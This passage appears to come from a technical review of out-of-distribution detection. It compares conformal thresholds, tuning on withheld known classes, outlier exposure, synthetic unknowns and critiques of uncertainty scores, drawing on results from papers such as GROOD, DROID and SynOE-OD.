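$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s(X_i) \le s(x)\}}{n+1}$$

where $\#$ counts the calibration samples that score no higher than the new input. With 99 calibration pictures, the denominator is 100. A new picture that scores below all 99 has a p-value of 0.01. If four calibration pictures score at or below it, the p-value is 0.05, and if 60 do, it is 0.61. A developer who flags every picture with a p-value of 0.05 or less is therefore flagging those that score below the fifth-lowest calibration picture.

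If the new picture is a known sample from the same distribution as the calibration pictures, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 5% chance of falling in the lowest five. This holds for any network and any score, and ties can only make false alarms rarer.

However, the 5% is an average over possible calibration sets, and a developer has only one. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024) give the distribution of the actual false-alarm rate. For 99 calibration pictures and a 5% target, it is Beta(5, 95), so about nine in ten calibration sets give a rate between 2% and 9%. With 9,999 pictures, the range narrows to between 4.6% and 5.4%. They checked the formula on pictures of house numbers with a 10% target, using 53 calibration sets of 10,000 pictures and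 measuring each set's false-alarm rate on about 520,000 others. The distribution of measured rates closely matched the formula. Bates and colleagues offer stricter p-values that are valid for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%, but sometimes catch fewer unknowns.

None of these guarantees limits how many unknowns the detector misses. A detector that ignores the picture and draws its score at random still has valid p-values, so it flags 5% of known pictures, but it also flags only 5% of unknown ones. The generative models described earlier, which almost always rated house numbers as more probable than CIFAR-10 pictures, could do even worse, missing nearly every house number while keeping false alarms at 5%. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) limits its guarantee to clean data and notes that success at flagging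 outliers depends on the score.

A low false-alarm rate may not be enough for an operator who checks every flagged picture. If ten of 1,000 pictures are unknown, a 5% rate produces about 50 false alarms for at most ten correct ones. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which adjusts the cut-off to the whole batch of p-values, limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged pictures. But it needs a large calibration set. With 99 calibration pictures, no p-value can be lower than 0.01, so at a 10% limit the procedure would flag either at least 100 of the 1,000 pictures or none, and with only ten unknown pictures it would usually flag none.

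The calibration set must also be free of unknowns. Suppose five of the 99 pictures are unknowns included by mistake, and they have the five lowest scores. A new picture that scores just above those five and below all 94 knowns gets a p-value of 0.06, so the detector accepts it. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) finds that stray outliers in the calibration set often lower the false-alarm rate but make new outliers harder to detect.

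### Known classes as pretend unknowns

Validation samples from known classes are enough to set a threshold, but many detectors have other settings, which developers usually choose by how well they separate known samples from unknown ones. A developer without access to the unknown classes can withhold some known classes, treat them as unknown while tuning, and then train the final classifier on all the known classes. The withheld classes only stand in for unknown ones, because the final classifier learns to recognise them.

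In *Subject-Level Unknown-Identity Identification from Leap Motion Controller 2 Hand Landmarks*, Moharrer, Cifani and colleagues (2026) use this method to identify people by hand geometry. Each of the 21 people in their data takes a turn as the test unknown. The researchers withhold one of the other 20, train on the remaining 19 and find the threshold at which the rate of missed unknowns equals the rate of rejected knowns. They then train on all 20 and apply that threshold unchanged to the test unknown.

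With the best classifier, the detector missed 15% of the samples from the test unknown class and rejected 8% of the known samples, so the balance found with the pretend unknown class did not carry over exactly. The 8% is probably too low, because the evaluation used the complete dataset, which appears to include the known samples used for training.

### Tuning detectors without given unknowns

Mondal and colleagues extend the idea to detectors with several settings. Their procedure has five steps:

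1. Choose $M$ of the known classes at random as pretend unknowns and train a network on the rest. Do this $N$ times with different random choices.
2. For each network, draw $S$ balanced samples of pictures from the remaining known classes and the pretend unknowns.
3. Search for the detector settings $\phi$ that work best on average across all the networks and samples.
4. Repeat for several values of $M$, test each result on freshly drawn samples, and keep the best.
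5. Use those settings on the original network, which has learned all the classes.

Step 3 minimises

$$\ell(\phi \mid M) = \frac{1}{NS}\sum_{i,\,j} L(d_\phi;\, f_i,\, K_{ij},\, U_{ij})$$

Here $d_\phi$ is the detector, $f_i$ is one of the $N$ networks, and $K_{ij}$ and $U_{ij}$ are the known and pretend-unknown pictures in one of its $S$ samples. The loss $L$ falls as AUROC rises. They search with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier trials to choose which settings to try next. For CIFAR-10 they try one to five pretend-unknown classes, with ten random choices for each number, which means training 50 extra networks. They acknowledge that this would take a lot of computation for large language models.

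They compare the method with two cheaper sources of tuning samples. The first is Gaussian noise, in which each pixel value comes from a normal distribution with a mean of 128 and a standard deviation of 32, 64 or 128. Noise images are strictly auxiliary unknowns under the definitions used here, although nobody has to collect them. The second is adversarial perturbation, which takes a known picture $x$ with label $y$ and changes each pixel slightly in the direction that increases the classifier's loss $\mathcal{L}$:

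$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x, y))$$

They try an $\epsilon$ of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.1, and treat the altered pictures as unknown.

The table compares the three approaches for two detectors, PLF and ASH. PLF reshapes a network's features with a function that has seven settings, while ASH removes small feature values and has one setting. The figures are AUROCs averaged over the OpenOOD test sets for each known set, and the ImageNet-1K figures come from a ResNet-50 network.

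| Detector | Known set | Gaussian noise | Adversarial pictures | Pretend unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLF | CIFAR-10 | 86.0% | 87.6% | 89.3% |
| PLF | CIFAR-100 | 67.6% | 80.1% | 80.9% |
| PLF | ImageNet-200 | 81.5% | 80.3% | 87.1% |
| PLF | ImageNet-1K | 84.5% | 84.2% | 86.4% |
| ASH | CIFAR-10 | 77.9% | 81.0% | 79.8% |
| ASH | CIFAR-100 | 79.1% | 79.2% | 79.0% |
| ASH | ImageNet-200 | 87.2% | 89.4% | 88.4% |
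| ASH | ImageNet-1K | 87.6% | 88.6% | 88.4% |

Tuning on pretend unknowns gave the best average for PLF on every known set, and also for VRA, a detector with three settings, but never for ASH. Mondal and colleagues suggest that a detector with many settings can overfit to noise or adversarial pictures. With CIFAR-100 as the known set, PLF had an AUROC on handwritten digits of 52%, barely above chance, after tuning on noise and 79% after tuning on pretend unknowns. Mondal and colleagues also write that their method was best for PLF on all five test sets for ImageNet-1K with ResNet-50, but by their own figures it was best on three.

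They also compare their settings with those chosen using OpenOOD's validation unknowns. Across five detectors and the two ImageNet known sets, the settings from pretend unknowns did better in eight of ten comparisons on near unknowns but worse in all ten on far ones. This makes sense because withheld ImageNet classes resemble the remaining ones. OpenOOD's settings also had an advantage on the far group, since the validation pictures come from OpenImage-O, one of the three far test sets. Mondal and colleagues call the two approaches generally comparable, but PLF lost about three points on far unknowns with both ImageNet sets.

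Step 4 is also weak because each value of $M$ produces different pretend unknowns, so a low loss may only mean that they were easy to detect. On ImageNet-200, the results reported for ASH, PLF and KNN (a detector based on distances to the nearest training samples) each match those for a value of $M$ that had, or tied for, the lowest average test AUROC of the four tried. Each result was about 0.9 points below that detector's best.

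### GROOD and the shape of the unknown

*Calibrated Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Generic Representation* (Vojíř, Šochman and colleagues, 2023) replaces pretend unknowns with a formula. Its detector, GROOD, takes features from CLIP, a network trained on pictures paired with text, and gives each picture two scores for every known class. One is the class's logit from a linear classifier, and the other measures how close the picture's features are to the class average. GROOD models the pairs of scores for each class as a two-dimensional normal distribution, $p(x \mid I)$.

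It then treats detection as a Neyman-Pearson problem. Among all rules that reject at most a share $\epsilon$ of a known class, it looks for the one that accepts the fewest unknowns:

$$\min_q \int_{q(x) \neq O} p(x \mid O)\,dx \quad \text{subject to} \quad \int_{q(x) \neq I} p(x \mid I)\,dx \le \epsilon$$

The rule $q$ assigns each input to $I$, the known class, or $O$, the unknowns. The best rule accepts an input when the ratio $p(x \mid I)/p(x \mid O)$ exceeds a threshold, which the developer sets to meet the limit $\epsilon$. GROOD finds this rule separately for each class with the same $\epsilon$, so every class has the same rejection rate. A single threshold on the logits would reject some classes more often than others. Unlike the conformal guarantee, this guarantee depends on the normal distribution fitting well.

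The ratio also requires $p(x \mid O)$, the distribution of unknowns, which a blind developer can't measure. Vojíř and colleagues assume a very broad normal distribution centred on zero for both scores. They reason that in a high-dimensional space, a random feature vector will usually be nearly at right angles to the direction of any known class, so its logit will be close to zero. They chose the other score's zero centre and the width of the distribution empirically.

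GROOD reached an AUROC of 98% on CIFAR-10 with six known and four unknown classes, although CLIP may have seen similar objects during its training. It reached 76% on house-number digits split the same way, compared with 97% for an earlier method. The GROOD paper attributes the lower score to stray digits at the edges of the pictures, which also affect CLIP's features. The AUROC was 54% on a difficult set of aircraft variants.

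### The assumptions in a blind method

Every blind method has to make some assumption about unknowns, and GROOD states its own openly. Thresholding the top softmax probability assumes that unknown inputs spread their probability across classes, but *Learning and the Unknown* warns that unknowns need not look uncertain to a learning system. Using withheld classes as pretend unknowns assumes that future unknowns will resemble them. Even Scheirer and colleagues rely on what they call a weak assumption, that every label is equally likely far from known data. Hsu and colleagues concede that without unknown samples a developer has to add assumptions or prior knowledge. A critic can fairly say that a developer who tunes on real unknowns has at least checked those assumptions against actual examples.

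Defenders of the blind view can reply that they fix their assumptions before the test and use the same ones for every unknown dataset, so the test can prove those assumptions wrong. For instance, Hsu and colleagues choose one setting without access to the benchmark's performance measure, which makes it harder to fit the setting to that benchmark. GROOD's poor result on aircraft is informative because nobody adjusted the detector for aircraft.

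I find this reply convincing for a method whose settings really do come from known samples alone.

The claim that a method was kept from unknown classes until the test is weaker when its designers chose constants by trial, as with the width of GROOD's distribution. If they tried those values on benchmark unknowns, the unknown classes influenced the method's design, even though it was not trained on any unknown samples.

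## The case for training and tuning on auxiliary unknown classes

Other researchers want developers to collect samples from outside the known classes and use them before the test. They argue that a classifier can't learn where a class ends from known samples alone, which is the same problem that led the system to label a raccoon a dog. *Synthetic Unknown Class Learning for Learning Unknowns* (Jang, 2021) describes the result as an overly general boundary, which handles known samples well but also accepts unknown samples as known.

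Developers can usually get some negatives easily. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, note that varied pictures and text are available in enormous quantities. They accept that nobody knows which unknowns will turn up in deployment, and they keep their auxiliary and test samples separate. They claim that a network can learn cues from auxiliary unknowns that also work on others. On this view, auxiliary unknowns are useful if the network learns more about the boundary with them than without them, even if they don't cover everything outside the known classes. A developer who refuses to use them discards that information. Oberdiek, Rottmann and Gottschalk (2018), in *Classification Uncertainty of Deep Neural Networks Based on Gradient Information*, call the blind version of their detector "puristic" and then train another version on a few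 hundred unknowns.

### Training on auxiliary unknowns

Outlier exposure adds a second term to a classifier's usual training loss. With $p_c(x)$ for the probability of class $c$ and $K$ known classes, the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{known}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{auxiliary}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\log p_c(x')\Big]$$

The first term falls as the classifier gives more probability to the correct class $y$ of a known picture $x$. The second is lowest when the classifier, given an auxiliary unknown $x'$, spreads its probability evenly over the known classes. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two terms. Hendrycks and colleagues set it to 0.5 for pictures and 1 for text, values they chose early on with a separate set of validation unknowns.

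Dhamija and colleagues proposed the entropic open-set loss in the same year. They define it for one sample at a time:

$$J_E(x) = \begin{cases} -\log p_y(x) & \text{if } x \text{ is a known sample of class } y\\[4pt] -\dfrac{1}{K}\displaystyle\sum_{c=1}^{K}\log p_c(x) & \text{if } x \text{ is an auxiliary unknown}\end{cases}$$

For a softmax classifier, this is nearly the same loss as outlier exposure, apart from the weight $\lambda$.

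An older method gives the network an extra output for "unknown". The network then outputs $K+1$ probabilities, and its loss on an auxiliary unknown is $-\log p_{K+1}(x)$.

Suppose the known classes are airplane, bird and truck, and the developer uses a picture of an apple as an auxiliary unknown. The table gives the loss for several possible outputs, using natural logarithms.

| Airplane | Bird | Truck | Unknown | Outlier exposure (second term, before weighting) or entropic loss | Extra-class loss |
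|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 5% | no such output | 2.03 | – |
| 60% | 20% | 20% | no such output | 1.24 | – |
| 33% | 33% | 33% | no such output | 1.10 | – |
| 85% | 5% | 5% | 5% | – | 3.00 |
| 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | – | 1.39 |
| 5% | 5% | 5% | 85% | – | 0.16 |

Outlier exposure and the entropic loss reward the even spread in the third row. The extra-class loss rewards a high "unknown" probability, regardless of how the rest is divided among the known classes. After training with an extra class, the system can reject a picture whenever "unknown" has the highest probability. With the other two losses, the developer must choose a threshold for the top probability.

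Hendrycks and colleagues took classifiers that were already trained and briefly trained them further with outlier exposure. For the outliers, they used pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large web collection, with the CIFAR pictures removed, for the CIFAR classifiers, and sentences from Wikipedia for the text classifiers. The figures are AUROCs for the top softmax probability, averaged over several sets of test unknowns.

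| Known set | Without outlier exposure | With outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.1% | 87.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 64.9% | 92.2% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 66.5% | 90.6% |
| 20 Newsgroups (forum posts) | 82.7% | 97.7% |
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank (film reviews) | 61.6% | 89.3% |

These gains are large and don't require auxiliary unknowns that look like the test ones. A house-number classifier that was already good at rejecting unknowns got better at rejecting emojis and letters from street signs after further training on natural photographs. Outlier exposure also works with generative models, which have no class probabilities. For these models, the second term penalises the model unless it assigns known samples a higher probability than auxiliary ones by a set margin. This made models less prone to the error described earlier, of assigning house numbers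 a higher probability than the CIFAR-10 pictures they were trained on.

Outlier exposure is less useful when the unknowns are subtle. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) reports that random natural images are not very informative for finding manufacturing defects. A photograph of a beach, for example, probably teaches a network little about a hairline scratch on a metal part. The paper also reports that the method struggles when the known data are very diverse.

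Auxiliary pictures from the web may include known classes. If a developer trains a dog classifier to be unsure about a downloaded collection that contains dogs, one term of the loss rewards confidence on dogs while the other penalizes it. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that cleaning such collections by hand is expensive, so they sort the pictures during training with two thresholds on the energy score. Clearly familiar pictures join the known training data under their predicted class, clearly unfamiliar ones serve as auxiliary unknowns, and the method discards the rest. Because the sorting depends on the classifier's own scores, an unknown picture that the classifier confidently mistakes for a dog will enter the training data as a dog.

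### Tuning a detector's settings

A developer can also leave the network alone and use auxiliary unknowns to tune the detector that reads its outputs. ODIN, the detector that Hsu and colleagues criticised for this, has two settings. One is a temperature $T$, which divides the logits before the softmax. The other is a step size $\epsilon$, which controls how much the detector alters each picture before scoring it:

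$$p_c(x;T) = \frac{e^{z_c/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}, \qquad \tilde{x} = x + \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log \max_c p_c(x;T)\big)$$

The temperature can change which of two inputs looks more familiar. Suppose a three-class network gives one input logits of 9, 5 and 5 and another logits of 9, 6 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their top probabilities are 96.5% and 95.2%, so the first input looks more familiar. At a temperature of 10, they are 43% and 47%, so the second does. If one input is known and the other unknown, only one of these temperatures ranks them correctly. A developer with labelled examples of both can try several temperatures and keep the one that gives the best AUROC.

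The step size works similarly. It sets how far the alteration nudges every pixel in the direction that makes the classifier more confident. A tiny step barely separates known pictures from unknown ones, while a large one may make everything look familiar. Hsu and colleagues choose the step using only known pictures, so they can't check its effect on unknown ones. With auxiliary unknowns, a developer can measure the separation directly.

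The best-known version of the Mahalanobis detector has more settings to tune. It measures the distance to the nearest class centre in several layers of the network and adds the results together:

$$s(x) = \sum_{\ell} \alpha_\ell\, M_\ell(x)$$

Here $M_\ell(x)$ is the distance score from layer $\ell$, and $\alpha_\ell$ is its weight. A logistic regression learns the weights from known samples and auxiliary unknowns, so the choice of unknowns can determine which layers get the most weight. If the developer tunes on random noise, an early layer that responds to fine texture may separate the noise from the known samples perfectly and get most of the weight. The detector could then fail to flag a photograph of an apple as unknown, because its texture is ordinary.

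Some developers even tune their settings separately for each source of test unknowns. Hendrycks and colleagues say that ODIN and a method that trains on generated pictures were tuned this way, so they don't consider those results directly comparable with their own. A developer who tunes on auxiliary unknowns can instead choose the settings once and keep them for every test.

Oberdiek and colleagues show how much a few unknowns can change a tuned detector. They trained a network on handwritten digits and measured its uncertainty on each input in many ways, including entropy and the size of the weight changes the network would need if its prediction were correct. A second, small network combined these measures to judge whether to trust the prediction. They trained this second network first on digits alone and then with 200 samples from each of up to three unknown sources. The table gives AUROCs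 for separating correctly classified digits from five kinds of unknown, and from just one of them, notMNIST, which contains letters in different fonts and was never used in training.

| Training data for the small network | All five unknown sources | notMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Digits only | 80.6% | 85.9% |
| Digits and uniform noise | 95.5% | 93.2% |
| The same, plus CIFAR-10 | 96.4% | 94.5% |
| The same, plus Omniglot characters | 96.6% | 94.9% |
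| No small network, entropy alone | 96.0% | 95.4% |

Adding just 200 noise images, which are easy to generate, raised the overall AUROC by 15 points. But most of that gain made up for what the small network had lost relative to entropy alone. Entropy, which needs no unknowns, was 0.6 points behind the best version overall and beat it on notMNIST. Three of the five sources in the overall figure had also supplied training samples. The experiment is good evidence that a detector with many inputs needs some unknowns, but weaker evidence that a simple score does.

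### Setting a threshold

A developer can use known samples to measure how many known pictures a threshold rejects. Auxiliary unknowns let the developer also estimate how many unknown pictures it accepts, and so weigh the two errors against each other.

Suppose a threshold rejects 5% of known pictures and accepts 40% of the auxiliary unknowns, while a slightly higher one rejects 7% and accepts 15%. If 100 of the next 1,000 pictures are unknown and behave like the auxiliary ones, the higher threshold rejects 18 more known pictures but accepts 25 fewer unknowns. A developer with only known samples could measure the increase in rejections but would have no estimate of the drop in accepted unknowns. The usual 95% acceptance rate for known samples is a convention, and results on the auxiliary set can give the developer a reason to depart from it.

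The estimate assumes that future unknowns will score like the auxiliary ones and that the developer has some idea of how common they will be. Their frequency can't be estimated from the auxiliary set, because the developer decides how many samples to put in it.

### Synthesising auxiliary unknowns

Developers who can't collect suitable unknowns can try to make them. Random noise is the easiest to make, but it doesn't always help with training. When Hendrycks and colleagues used pictures distorted with noise for outlier exposure, the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting other unknowns.

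Generative adversarial networks (GANs) produce more realistic samples. A GAN has a generator that makes pictures and a discriminator trained to distinguish them from real ones, and training one improves the other. To make unknowns, developers add another training goal, such as producing pictures near the classifier's boundaries, and train the classifier to have low confidence on them. A related method makes "counterfactual" pictures, which are close to known samples in feature space but belong to no known class. For example, a counterfactual of a handwritten 3 might keep most of its strokes without being a readable digit.

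Jang objects that counterfactual images stay too close to the known classes, even though unknowns far from those classes can also fool a classifier. He also found that his earlier GAN produced samples that were all alike at each stage of training. Hendrycks and colleagues consider synthetic samples unnecessary when varied real ones are available.

Other methods work with features instead of pictures. The simplest mixes the features of two samples from different known classes:

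$$h_{\text{mixed}} = a\,h_i + (1-a)\,h_j, \qquad 0 < a < 1$$

*BootOOD* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) explains why such mixtures can resemble near unknowns. Late in training, the class centres in a network's feature space tend to lie at equal distances from their common centre and to spread as far apart as possible. A mixture of two class centres lies between them and closer to the common centre. With ten classes, an equal mixture is two-thirds as far from the common centre as the class centres are. BootOOD trains the network to place these mixtures even closer to the common centre, so that a short distance from it is a sign of an unknown.

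BootOOD reached an AUROC of 83% on near unknowns for CIFAR-100, and the paper reports that this beat four methods trained on real auxiliary unknowns. However, the result depends on which score is computed from the network's output. The length of the feature vector gave 92% on CIFAR-10 but only 43% on CIFAR-100, where the paper uses entropy instead. Wang and colleagues say that they chose the score for each dataset using only known validation samples. On all three datasets, the chosen score also had the highest AUROC on the test unknowns. A few auxiliary unknowns would have been useful for this choice, because known samples alone can't be used to measure how well a score separates them from unknowns.

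Mixtures always fall between known classes. VOS, a method for object detectors, instead fits a normal distribution to the features of each known class and draws "virtual outliers" from its low-density outer regions. These can lie in any direction from the class centre. But they are points in feature space, and it might be that no picture of a real object would produce them.

### Mixtures and open-domain questions in DROID

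*DROID* (Rashwan, Zawbaa and colleagues, 2025) combines synthetic and real negatives to train chatbots to recognise requests they can't handle. For example, a bank's assistant trained on requests about lost cards and exchange rates might be asked for a recipe. DROID turns each request into features with two language encoders and passes them to a classifier with an extra output for out-of-scope requests. In each pass through the training data, it uses 500 synthetic negatives made by mixing known requests, along with 500 real questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset unrelated to the chatbot's job.

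A mixture of a lost-card request and an exchange-rate request lies between two kinds of request that the assistant handles, where it could easily mistake a new request for a known one. A question about medieval history is much further from both. Rashwan and colleagues conclude that mixtures are often more useful than large amounts of unrelated text.

That may be true, but the published experiments don't test it. They increase both kinds of negatives together, from 10 of each to 1,000 of each, so their effects can't be separated. On two of the three datasets, performance on unknown requests was already high with very few negatives of either kind. DROID also beat an earlier method that uses the same two sources of negatives. On CLINC-150, a set of requests to a virtual assistant, DROID's average F1 score for unknown requests was 96%, compared with 85% for the earlier method. (F1 combines the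 share of flagged requests that are unknown with the share of unknown requests that the system flags.) Since both methods use the same types of negatives, much of the improvement probably comes from the encoders or the decision rule.

The paper also gives two inconsistent accounts of how it sets its threshold. In several places it says it uses only known requests. But where it describes the experiments, it says it adds 221 open-domain negatives to the validation data and chooses the threshold that best separates known from unknown requests. If the second account is right, the results don't show how well the threshold would work without those negatives.

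### Objects painted into street scenes

In images from car cameras, an unknown is often a single object in an otherwise familiar scene. An object detector draws a box around each object and assigns it a class. Training teaches the detector to treat everything unlabeled in the training images as background, so it may draw no box around a sheep on the road. An uncertainty score can't help in that case, because the detector only scores the boxes it draws.

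Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, address this by painting unknown objects into the training pictures. Their method, SynOE-OD, has four steps:

1. Ask ChatGPT for objects that would be unusual in a street. The list has 90 entries, including penguin, sofa and tire.
2. Use Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to replace some known objects with these or to place them on empty road.
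3. Check each result with Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects from a text description. It tightens the box, removes the box if nothing appeared, and detects cases in which the generator painted another car instead of a penguin. The method restores the original picture in those cases.
4. Train an object detector on the edited pictures, with one extra class for all the unusual objects.

Ilyas and colleagues report average precision on a benchmark of real road pictures. This score rises when a detector finds more objects, draws more accurate boxes and raises fewer false alarms. The best of their three detectors scored 58%, 29% and 39% on the three test sets, compared with 49%, 23% and 23% for the strongest earlier method. In a separate comparison on one set, their detector found 474 of 557 obstacles, with 471 false alarms, while VOS, trained on the same original pictures, found 16.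 Precision on known objects fell by at most about two points.

Some of these objects weren't entirely new to the detector, because 20 of the 90 painted classes also occur in the test sets. Ilyas and colleagues therefore retrained two detectors, once without those 20 classes and once without 20 classes that don't occur in the test sets. The figures are average precision.

| Detector | Training classes | RoadObstacle | RoadAnomaly | LostAndFound |
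|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-DETR | All 90 | 48.7% | 26.0% | 32.0% |
| DINO-DETR | Without 20 that occur in the tests | 47.2% | 25.8% | 30.5% |
| DINO-DETR | Without 20 that don't | 48.3% | 25.9% | 31.5% |
| Grounding DINO | All 90 | 54.3% | 29.3% | 29.2% |
| Grounding DINO | Without 20 that occur in the tests | – | 28.4% | 25.6% |
| Grounding DINO | Without 20 that don't | – | 27.7% | 25.1% |

DINO-DETR lost at most 1.5 points when the researchers removed the shared classes. Grounding DINO lost 3.6 points on LostAndFound, but 4.1 when they instead removed classes that don't occur in the tests. They conclude that the loss comes from less variety, not from the absence of the particular test objects. The Grounding DINO figures fit this conclusion well. However, removing the shared classes hurt DINO-DETR slightly more than removing the other classes did on all three test sets, though most of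 the differences are small.

The test also leaves many similar classes in place. Eleven of the 20 shared classes are animals, but around 50 other animals stay on the list. A detector that was never trained on a painted sheep may still have been trained on goats and deer. The experiment is therefore better evidence that detectors can recognise a new animal after training on other animals than that they can recognise an entirely new type of object.

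Label quality mattered far more than these 20 classes. In one experiment, precision on RoadObstacle was 47% with the corrected boxes and 1% with the original ones. Leaving the 20 shared classes unlabeled in the pictures lowered precision on RoadAnomaly by six to nine points, because the detectors learned to treat those objects as background.

### One class for everything unknown

SynOE-OD puts penguins, sofas and tires into a single class, and critics of the extra-class method think such a class is too varied to learn. Dhamija and colleagues point out that the method forces the network to map every unknown to one region of feature space, even those that resemble a known class. They trained a network on handwritten digits, with Latin letters as the extra class, and tested it on characters from Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. Most of the characters landed in the region for unknowns,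 but many overlapped with the digits, and the network gave some a high probability of being a particular digit.

The entropic loss avoids this because it does not require a separate region. A letter that looks like a 1 can have features similar to those of a 1, as long as the final probabilities are even. If the network's last layer only multiplies the features by weights, setting all the features to zero makes the probabilities even. Dhamija and colleagues build on this with the Objectosphere loss, which also pushes the features of auxiliary unknowns towards zero and those of known samples above a minimum length. *Raman spectroscopy in open world learning settings using the Objectosphere approach* (2021) applied both losses to light-scattering measurements of 20 amino acids and found that Objectosphere reduced inconclusive results by 89% compared with the entropic loss.

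Jang keeps the idea of unknown classes but uses ten of them. His GAN receives a class number from one to ten and has to make a sample that a classifier assigns to that class. It can't satisfy all ten by producing the same picture, so the samples have to vary. At the test, the score for being unknown is

$$\Big(1 - \max_{c} q_c(x)\Big) \times \sum_{u=1}^{10} p_u(x)$$

where $q_c$ comes from a classifier trained only on known classes, and $p_u$ is the probability that a second classifier gives to synthetic class $u$. If the top known probability is 60% and the ten synthetic classes together get 70%, the score is 0.4 × 0.7, or 0.28. An input needs both low confidence from the first classifier and a high total from the second to score highly. But nothing makes the ten classes correspond to real categories, and ten was Jang's own choice.

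Ilyas and colleagues answer the objection with their results, in which a single extra class transferred from painted objects to real ones, even when classes were removed from the list. One class may be enough for road scenes, where the unknowns appear in similar settings and the model mainly has to detect that an object is there. A general image classifier has a harder task, because its unknowns can be anything from a new breed of dog to a page of text.

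## The case against using unknown classes to judge uncertainty

Some researchers don't accept tests on unknown classes as a measure of a model's uncertainty. They argue that a model can detect unknown classes without having good uncertainty, or the reverse. Most supporters of blind and calibrated protocols do accept the tests, though they disagree about what developers may use beforehand.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

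Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data, and collecting more data doesn't reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, which more data can reduce. *Unified uncertainty calibration* (Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz, 2023) gives the example of a classifier for cows and camels. A picture too blurry to show which animal it contains should raise aleatoric uncertainty, and a picture of a screwdriver should raise epistemic uncertainty.

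A common way to separate the two is to train $M$ networks, average their predictions $p_1, \dots, p_M$ into $\bar{p}$, and split the entropy $H$ of the average:

$$H(\bar{p}) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The last term, the mutual information, measures how much the networks disagree. Suppose two networks both give "cow" 50% and "camel" 50%. Each prediction has an entropy of 0.69, and so does their average, so all the uncertainty is aleatoric. If one network gives "cow" 100% and the other gives "camel" 100%, the average is still 50% for each class, but all the uncertainty is epistemic. A detector that uses only the entropy of the average can't distinguish these cases, so it may reject a blurry image of a cow as readily as an image of a screwdriver.

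Researchers also use "epistemic" in two senses. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz relate it to how unusual an input is compared with the training inputs, which makes epistemic uncertainty about a screwdriver high almost by definition. In the Bayesian work described below, it is uncertainty about which model explains the data, so epistemic uncertainty about the screwdriver is high only if the plausible models predict different things for it.

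### Confidence far from the training data

A two-class logistic model shows how a classifier can be confident about inputs unlike anything in its training data. It computes the probability of class B as

$$p(B \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

The boundary between the classes is where $w \cdot x + b = 0$. At any other point, $w \cdot x + b$ equals the length of $w$ times the signed distance from the boundary, so confidence depends only on that distance. Suppose each input has two measurements, with $w = (2, 0)$ and $b = 0$, and the training samples cluster around $(-1, 0)$ for class A and $(1, 0)$ for class B.

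| Input | Position | Top probability |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Halfway between the clusters | 50% |
| (1, 0) | Centre of class B | 88% |
| (1, 100) | Far from both clusters | 88% |
| (10, 0) | Far beyond class B | Over 99.9999% |

A threshold of 80% rejects the first input, which could be an ambiguous sample of a known class, and accepts the last two. The model has learned to separate A from B, but its training did not penalise confidence on other inputs.

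Deep networks have more complicated boundaries, but Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz note that networks with ReLU units, which set negative values to zero, are also notorious for growing overconfident far from the training data. Pixel values have a limited range, so no photograph can lie arbitrarily far from that data. But even a less extreme unknown picture may get a confident prediction if it shares the features that separate one known class from another.

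### The argument of Li and colleagues

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest version of the argument. It argues that scores computed from logits do not distinguish uncertainty about which known class is right from uncertainty about whether any of them is, and that scores computed from features, such as the Mahalanobis distance, do not distinguish being far from the training features from being unknown. It describes both errors as fundamental, with no easy fix.

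In one experiment, a network trained on the airplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10 reached 95% accuracy. It could do this without learning what separates cats from dogs. The features it produced for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 54% for detecting them.

They then looked for the same problem in four networks trained on ImageNet. The unknowns came from Textures, iNaturalist and ImageNet-OOD, which contains pictures of other classes from the larger ImageNet collection. For each unknown set, they trained a linear classifier, the "Oracle", on the features of both known and unknown pictures and tested it on new ones. They call the remaining errors irreducible, which goes too far because a nonlinear classifier might separate some pictures that a linear one can't. But the Oracle still couldn't cleanly separate the harder unknowns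 from the known pictures, even though it was trained on examples of the unknowns, which a blind detector never sees.

Other errors came from features that don't help detect the unknowns being tested. Li and colleagues compressed the features to between 32 and 256 combinations and kept the number that worked best for each unknown set. This raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 10 points on average. However, a developer needs the unknown pictures to choose that number, and a number that works well for one set can hurt detection on another. With one network, 32 combinations worked best for ImageNet-OOD but made Textures and iNaturalist harder to detect.

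Logits indicated low confidence on some known pictures and high confidence on some unknown ones. Many ImageNet pictures contain objects from several known classes, and the networks were less certain about these than about other known pictures. The AUROC was about 60% when only these pictures were compared with ImageNet-OOD. The networks were as confident on the striped pictures in Textures as on known classes, so detection was close to chance. Across 14 networks and the three unknown sets, the top softmax probability had an average FPR95 of 67%.

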